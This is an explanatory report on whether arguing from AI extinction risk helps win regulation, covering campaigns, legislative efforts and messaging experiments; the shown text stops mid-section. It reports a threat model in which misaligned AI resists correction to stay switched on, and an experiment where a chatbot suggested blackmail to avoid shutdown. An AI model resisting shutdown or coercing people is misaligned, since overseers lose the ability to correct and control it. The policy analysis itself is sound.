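# Arguing for AI Regulation from Existential Risk: Does It Help or Hinder?

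## What is the existential-risk argument for AI regulation, and what would count as helping?

The existential-risk argument for AI regulation is that governments should restrict or supervise the development of advanced artificial intelligence because it could wipe out humanity or permanently end people's control over their own future. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the mathematician I. J. Good raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. It became a prominent political argument in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

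People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whether arguing from existential risk helps to get them. Some think only a threat to survival will move a legislature. Others think talk of extinction puts voters off or pulls attention from harms that are already here. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what would count as helping.

### The argument, step by step

A fairly complete version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from many AI companies' stated aim of building systems that surpass people at every cognitive task, usually called artificial superintelligence. They think it could come soon,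 partly because AI may take over AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next.

The next step in the argument is that AI systems are hard to control. A modern system's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, rather than on instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those weights what the system will do in a new situation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

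Such a mismatch could be dangerous in a very capable system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.) A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction, and it might succeed if it were much more intelligent than its makers.

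The existential-risk argument differs from ordinary worries about dangerous products because it concerns a loss humanity could not reverse. Scher and colleagues accept that AI might bring wars, economic upheaval or new biological weapons, but think humanity would probably survive them. If humanity permanently lost power to machines, it would have no chance to try again. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments could lose the means to restrain AI before they decide to use them, as chips spread, algorithms improve or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett recommends acting early because the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it.

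Competition discourages companies from slowing down, since one that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats loss of control as a separate danger of an arms race between states, one that policymakers know less well than the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. People who make the existential-risk argument therefore conclude that governments must act, and MIRI adds that they must act together.

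Experts dispute much of this. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers find extinction plausible while others do not, because they expect either that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. That judgement is now dated, because it rested on evidence published before December 2025, and the length of task that AI agents could complete alone had by then been doubling about every seven months.

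Advocates reply that they do not need certainty. The philosopher Huw Price gives the underlying principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should attend to it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers estimated it at closer to 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten eight billion people, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

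One objection is that this reasoning would justify forbidding almost anything, as long as someone could imagine a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

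Still, the principle only justifies taking the risk seriously, not any particular law. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe several ways a government might respond, including a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else does, which they reject as too dangerous. But a politician who believes that superintelligence is coming and that rivals will not stop could take the same warnings as a reason to race.

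### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and present harms

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines existential risks as those that threaten humanity with extinction, lasting disempowerment, or a collapse too severe to recover from. The standard example is a superintelligent system that permanently escapes human control. Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction, since that is what most of the public debate is about.

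A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity as a whole could survive. If a small group used AI to design a pathogen and killed a million people, that would be a catastrophe, but it would not end humanity's prospects. It also would not require superintelligence or any system that pursued its own goals. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as when someone uses it to make a pornographic deepfake of a classmate.

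Each of these tends to come with its own policies. Fear of extinction supports the most drastic ones. Scher and colleagues want a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and put inspectors in data centres. That limit is severe, because training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

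Arguments from catastrophic risk more often support requiring developers of the most capable models to test for dangerous abilities, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, mostly by choice, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write similar practices into law. Arguments from present harms support privacy rules, checks on biased automated decisions, ways for injured people to claim compensation, and bans on sexual deepfakes.

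These categories overlap, however. Incident reports can be useful whatever the incident. Scher and colleagues point out that people might support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, even if they have no view about runaway machines. Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, which makes evidence from polls and legislation harder to interpret. A voter who tells a pollster that AI could be catastrophic may be thinking of a cyberattack, and a bill on "catastrophic risk" may exist because its sponsor worries about extinction but prefers not to say so.

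### Framing and salience

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, and so the reason it gives for acting. In the United States, for example, a supporter of background checks on gun buyers can present the checks as a way to keep weapons from violent criminals, while an opponent can present the same checks as a first step towards a government list of gun owners.

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, which is separate from their opinion on it. For example, in a 2019 poll that The Conversation describes, 93% of Americans wanted background checks on all gun sales, yet few voters treated gun control as a top priority.

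The same gap had already affected a gun-control bill. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, around 90% of Americans backed wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate blocked them. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013) attribute this to voters having only one vote to cast on many issues. A senator loses little by disappointing a large majority that votes on other issues, but may lose a seat by angering a minority that votes on guns. Consistent with their model, senators closer to re-election were more likely to vote against gun control.

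### From message to law

For a frame to make it into law through public opinion, roughly the following has to happen. People have to notice the message, believe it, and rank the issue high enough that it could change how they vote. Politicians have to see this and respond, and someone has to draft a bill that addresses the concern. The bill then has to get through committees, lobbying, floor votes and a possible veto.

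A frame can succeed at one of these points and fail at the next. The public believed in background checks, and 55 senators supported a drafted bill, five short of the number needed, according to PBS's *Polls show voters want increased gun restrictions, so why the political disconnect?* (2016). Too few voters would have punished a senator for voting no.

Research on framing in general points to a similar drop-off. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political frames. The frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour, and the effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. AI campaigners nearly always face competing frames, since their opponents can talk about lost innovation or China. A campaign could therefore truthfully report that its message changes minds even if it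 prompts almost no one to write to legislators.

Policy often differs from what the majority wants, even when majority opinion is settled. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Salience was among the largest influences on the mismatch, according to the paper's abstract, as reproduced on the political science site Good Authority. Researchers writing about education policy on The Loop, a political science blog, call high salience necessary but not sufficient for public opinion to matter at all.

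That may be too strong for AI, because a message can also reach lawmakers directly. A scientist may persuade a committee chair in a private briefing without voters noticing. This route has a different risk, because lobbyists can easily weaken a bill that has an influential sponsor but no public support.

### Three outcomes that "help" could mean

If the argument reaches a legislature, success could mean three things. The most modest would be an AI law of any kind, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes. A narrower success would be a law aimed at catastrophic risk. The third, which matters most to people who believe the argument, would be a law that makes disaster less likely.

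The same frame could help with one of these and hurt another. Warnings about extinction might make voters uneasy about AI in general, and legislators might respond with a popular law on children's chatbots that does not reduce catastrophic risk. Or the warnings might lead to a law on catastrophic risk that takes up time the legislature would have spent on bias and privacy, so that fewer AI laws pass overall. A sponsor facing complaints about heavy-handed rules might also cut a bill down to little more than paperwork, and most news reports would still count its passage as a victory.

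Regulating urgently also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

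How much a law helps also depends on who is judging. Barnett and Scher regard a world of light government intervention as extremely unsafe, so by their standard a law that requires tests and published safety plans achieves little unless it leads to something stronger. Someone whose main fear is an engineered pandemic could reasonably call the same law a large gain. Any claim that the existential-risk argument helped must also compare the result with what would have happened if campaigners had stayed silent or had spent the same effort talking about jobs.

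### What experiments, polls and legislative histories can show

Experiments are the best evidence of cause. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to see headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or no headlines, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond random variation came from the headlines. In the first study, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The outcomes measured went no further than signing a petition. Experiments of this type cannot measure how a senator votes or reproduce months of argument from the other side.

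Polls measure how many people hold a view and, if the pollster asks, how high they rank it. They are weak evidence about causes, and they can overstate support for a proposal. In a Pew Research Center (2013) poll, 81% favoured background checks in general, but only 73% wanted the Senate bill to pass. Among conservative Republicans, support fell from 77% for checks on private sales to 50% for new legislation. Background checks also did worse in state ballot measures than in surveys (The Trace, 2022). Polls on AI bills that few people have heard of deserve at least as much caution.

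Of these sources, only legislative histories (the drafts, amendments, speeches, votes and vetoes behind a bill) deal with laws directly. But each bill happens only once, so if one justified by catastrophic risk fails, the record may not show whether the cause was that argument, industry lobbying or the legislative calendar. Politicians also do not always give their real reasons. The record is more useful for checking claims that a particular argument got a law passed. If an AI law's sponsors and supporters talked only about children and deepfakes, a campaigner who credits fear of extinction needs other evidence.

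## Who uses the argument, and how do campaigners disagree about it?

Since 2023, campaigners have made the existential-risk argument to AI companies, legislators and the public. Their demands have grown from a six-month pause to an outright ban.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The first demand to attract wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023. Its signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign, according to Fortune (2023), and the total later reached 31,810.

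Extinction was only part of the letter's case. The worries it listed ranged from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to loss of control over civilisation. The proposed policies were also varied, and included watermarks for synthetic media and the tracking of large pools of computing power. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it did not want to stop all AI research. No general pause followed, and companies went on to train far more powerful systems.

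Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It made no demands, so executives could sign it without agreeing to change anything. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. Since then, the statement has mattered mainly as a credential, because lobbyists can show politicians the list of names.

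In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

The sentence that people sign gives no reason for the ban. In a preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. Signatories can pick whichever worries them, which probably helps explain why such a wide range of people signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our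 kids" and sell advertising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the developers' own warnings of extinction, and denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense".

The institute was less careful in its publicity than in its statement. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 5% favoured unregulated development, and Tegmark's figure seems to count everyone else. In the same poll, 64% wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe.

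Within a year, legislators in two countries had proposed bans. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until guidelines were in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, while some of the industry's leaders were also asking Congress for rules. A lobbying group wrote the other bill, which was proposed in Britain.

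*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave general readers the starkest version of the argument. They think that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They call for a worldwide halt, for which Scher and colleagues at the same institute drafted a treaty. Soares has argued the case on podcasts such as Clearer Thinking. It is hard to trace any law or bill to the book, but it gave other campaigners and video makers something to discuss.

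### ControlAI and the British parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, took the argument directly to legislators. When it began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, it had no contacts among them and about three staff working on the effort. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

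Those figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza). The post has two authors, both members of a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Fortune (2026) also put the number at more than 125 in July, as did ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, in August, so recruitment to the statement seems to have levelled off.

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, had briefed more than 70 of these parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. She wrote to people she did not know, kept writing until they answered, and asked those she met to introduce her to colleagues. Most of the people she met knew little about AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

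In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains how she raised extinction in a 45-minute meeting. If she simply asserted the risk, the politician would ask how it could happen, and she lacked the standing to make the case alone. So she first handed over the Center for AI Safety's statement and let the politician read the list of signatories. Some politicians objected that technology executives talk up AI to attract investment, and she answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely.

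At the start, people told ControlAI that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded. About one in three of the politicians García Martínez met did sign. According to lgonza's figures, by May 2026 the rate among politicians who had not already backed the campaign was close to one in two. These rates are high, but politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

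The statement is also milder than ControlAI's own position. Parliamentarians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that eminent people have called preventing extinction a priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", praise specialised AI for boosting growth, and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised. A politician could sign this while thinking extinction quite unlikely. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, a public petition with more than 200,000 signatures, is blunter, citing warnings that AI "threatens human extinction" and demanding immediate rules to prevent the development of dangerous models.

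The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a separate bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

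More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. By December Burnham was using part of the campaigners' argument, warning that AI could develop faster than people can control it (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?*), but his government had not accepted their policy.

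### Recruiting content creators

For roughly a decade, donors worried about existential risk paid mostly for work aimed at universities, think tanks and government. In 2026 several groups put more effort into reaching people on YouTube and TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced creators, including a former climate activist and someone who had made videos about novels. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, but they could cover workplace automation instead of catastrophe.

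The Future of Life Institute runs a similar scheme, which has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI pays established channels to cover the subject because they reach far more viewers than its own YouTube channel. According to its figures, all the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science series SciShow drew 1.8 million.

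Creators do not always believe the message. In a statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly". Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is mostly women, mainly discusses AI in terms of work.

The format also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. People who saw only the title could easily have thought a chatbot had killed someone.

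### Officials or the public?

ControlAI tries to persuade both officials and the public, so its results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these alone brought in between five and ten signatories. About 160 meetings brought in most of the rest. Per hour of anyone's effort, 45-minute meetings with politicians produced far more signatories than organising emails.

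But a campaign can collect signatures without changing the law. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Two of those eight changed national policy or the constitution, and both had wide public support. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. When the People's Pledge began campaigning for a referendum on European Union membership, 61% of the public already supported holding one. Eight campaigns chosen by sympathetic authors are weak evidence, but they fit the general finding that politicians respond more to issues that voters care about.

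ControlAI has also mostly met people who are not ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. A backbench MP can sign a statement or propose an amendment, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) describes a single plan for officials and the public. Informed officials would write national bans and an international agreement, and public demand would give those officials political backing. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, reports that about 30,000 people have sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American legislators. The group has also briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff, again asking for a worldwide ban.

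### Plain warnings or familiar harms

Advocates who agree that AI could end humanity still disagree about whether to lead with that claim. Soares wants people to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners notice embarrassment and will treat the danger as a shameful opinion if the speaker does. They are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks "we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more.

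Miotti gives what is probably the best reason for plain speaking. Stopping superintelligence would be expensive, and governments will not accept the cost, or keep accepting it, unless they understand what it is for. A treaty that kept American and Chinese companies from training their next models might cost those companies hundreds of billions of dollars. A government seems unlikely to accept that to protect teenagers from chatbots.

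The claim that honesty builds trust is less well supported. ControlAI's signatures show that bluntness does not always put politicians off, but not that politicians trust ControlAI more than they would trust a group that talked about jobs. The appeal to honesty also applies only to people who believe the extinction argument, and Green and Oganah would be less honest if they led with it.

The Centre for Future Generations (a think tank), the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing veterans) and the agency Blue State take the opposite view. In *From catastrophic to concrete*, they recommend leading with jobs and children. They think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential change moves, and see no connection to their own lives. When the groups tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk came last.

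Their best argument, however, is political. If enough people demand action on AI for any reason, politicians will want to be seen acting, and specialists can then propose rules that also reduce the larger dangers. This works only if specialists can steer that demand, which companies will also be trying to do.

The Future of Life Institute has often started from harms people already know and tried to connect them to larger ones. In October 2023, it and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, wrote to American politicians asking for three policies to deal with both present harms and future threats. In March 2026 it joined unions and a conservative think tank in a declaration about keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. That month it also began working with Florida's state government on harm to families from AI companions.

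The best reason for this approach is that people can learn about an unfamiliar harm from a familiar one. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, its developer usually did not intend it and could not reliably prevent it. A parent who understands why this happens also understands much of the worry about more powerful systems.

Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm, helped build support for a law that also covers fraud and terrorist content. But self-harm material, fraud and terrorist content are all things people post online. A harmful chatbot has much less in common with a machine that takes power from humanity, and some people who worry about the first may not go on to worry about the second.

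### Will support won on one ground carry another policy?

Plain speakers worry that a coalition built on jobs or children will break up when it has to back measures against extinction. How serious this problem is depends on the measure. Parents and people who fear extinction can both support a law requiring companies to report serious incidents. They can also both support mandatory testing, but then they have to agree on the tests, because checking whether a chatbot flirts with children doesn't show whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

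Gordon-Levitt and others endorsed a ban on superintelligence, although it might seem the hardest policy to support for any reason other than extinction. Sanders, who has spent a career on economic inequality, went further and wrote a bill. He is not a clear example of someone motivated by other concerns, because he had also appeared with Ladish in a video about superhuman AI and may have been persuaded of the extinction risk.

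The British campaign offers some evidence about whether people who back a mild policy will later back a strong one. By May, 93 members at Westminster had backed binding regulation, and in September more than 70 members asked for a ban. At least one, the Labour MP John McDonnell, supported both, though the published totals do not show how many others did. If the overlap is large, most supporters were willing to go further. But ControlAI had told these politicians about extinction from the start, so we cannot infer from them whether someone recruited through concern for children would do the same.

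A mixed coalition is most likely to fail because opponents win over parts of it with concessions. A government could offer unions money for retraining and parents an age limit on chatbots. Both groups would then have what they wanted, and the people worried about extinction would be left asking for a ban on their own. The same could happen to a campaign that leads with extinction, if a government offers a new safety institute instead of binding rules. A good way to test this would be to persuade separate groups of voters with arguments about jobs, children or extinction, offer each group a concession of this sort a few months later, and count how many still wanted the stronger law.

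## Does hearing about existential risk raise concern and support for regulation?

People who hear the case that AI could end humanity usually become more worried, at least for the rest of the day. They also tend to become more supportive of regulation, but that effect is less consistent, partly because most people already favour it. There is much less evidence on whether the message changes what people do or how long its effects last.

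### Fear, hope and a control group

The most direct test is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI, and the fourth was a control. All three articles warned that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the danger, to make readers afraid. Another gave more room to promising efforts to reduce the danger, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

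Participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Readers of the fearful article chose 1 a third as often as the control group did, and 9% of them chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group.

Roniger also asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that hope builds more support than fear.

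If the hint is right, Roniger's analysis offers an explanation. Fear was associated with greater support for regulation, but people found the hopeful article more credible than the fearful one and came away more convinced that regulation would work. Someone can be terrified of AI and still see no point in a new agency if they think the government can't prevent disaster. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which covers AI's effects on society in general, similarly recommends that advocates move away from stories of inevitable harm.

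Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the fearful article. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. Readers who have just learned that safety work is going well may see less reason to stop. If so, a campaign for a pause might need a darker message than a campaign for a regulator, even if both are motivated by the same concern.

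These explanations are less secure than the comparison with the control group. Roniger randomised which article people read, but could not randomise how frightened they felt or how effective they thought regulation would be. People who already liked government regulation may simply have said that it would work. Roniger also used only one article of each kind, so another difference in the writing could have produced the results. Roniger, who had funding from Lightspeed Grants, says the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat it with caution.

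### Wider warnings about AI

A larger American experiment from May 2024 tested warnings about AI in general. Its 3,165 participants read a one-sentence definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article praised AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write.

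The negative article reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The positive article made people keener on AI but did not significantly reduce their support for regulating it.

The negative article also lowered people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points, which gives a movement that relies on scientists' warnings some reason to worry. The true effects may be a little smaller than these figures, because the researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article and could not do the same for the control group.

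A passing mention of extinction seems to change opinions very little. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an earlier experiment in which the negative message was a single sentence, ending with the idea that AI "could spell the end of humanity". About 55% of people who read it supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a positive one. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

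Optimistic messages can weaken support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans, using messages about whether AI helps or harms the environment. People who read the positive message became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation may do better by promising a particular benefit than by praising AI in general, though two experiments on different subjects can't show that.

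### Surveys before and after

Several studies have no control group and ask people the same questions before and after they hear the message. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of these risks, has run many of them. In the first round, described in the group's *Paper Summary*, 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

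The second round took place in April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause. Fifty Americans saw each article or video. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the item. Items from Fox News raised concern least, and participants also trusted Fox least. But participants came from an online panel, and a commenter on the research warned that such panels lean liberal, so Fox items might raise more concern among Fox's own viewers.

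In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share of the same participants who wanted AI laboratories to pause rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories would not pause, rose from 22% to 35%. These changes are much larger than the controlled experiments suggest a single article would produce. One reason may be that a pause was a new idea on which few people had settled views. Another may be that participants who had just watched a video about the need for a pause, and then saw the same question again, could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

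That problem is worse in a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and asked whether it had changed their minds. About 80% said they had become more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and some may have said it did to be polite, especially as twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

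### The Harvard event

In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counter-arguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

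Survey participants estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

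The people who changed their estimates most were those who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This difference is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, but the groups are tiny.

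The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would respond. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A sceptical audience might have changed its views less, or it might have changed them more because it started out less concerned.

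Without a control group, the survey also cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher number because they felt they ought to after an hour with a persuasive speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Others may have changed their answers just because they had thought about the question for longer. Giving a control group a talk on a different subject and the same two surveys would have helped separate these effects.

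About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results exaggerate the change. The surveys also had no questions about laws, so they cannot show whether people who became more worried also became more supportive of regulation.

### Do worried people want regulation because they are worried?

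Surveys consistently find that people who see AI as risky are more likely to want it regulated. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that in a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans, these people were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, and found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation and cared more about safety relative to innovation.

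Raising people's sense of risk may not raise their support for laws. A cautious person may both see danger in AI and like strict rules for most things, but persuading a less cautious person that AI is dangerous would not give them the same liking for rules. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) found some sign of this in Germany and Spain, where support for strict oversight was related to people's general attitudes to risk. Wanting regulation could also lead people to call AI risky, if they distrust technology companies, want them regulated, and then describe AI in a way that fits that view.

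Greater concern about AI risk does not come with greater support for regulation in every group. Roniger noted in a later comment that Republicans in the experiment saw more risk than others but were less supportive of regulation. They may have doubted that a federal agency would help. Telling such people more about extinction might only make them more pessimistic.

Many people also support regulation already. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support in all seven countries. If someone already strongly agrees that AI needs regulation, a warning about extinction cannot raise their answer much. It might still make them care more about the issue or accept a stricter law, but asking whether they support regulation would not measure that.

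### Counter-arguments

Most of these studies presented the warning without a counterargument. The research group AI Impacts found the effect of including one almost by accident, while running informal polls on which arguments for AI risk people found convincing. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again.

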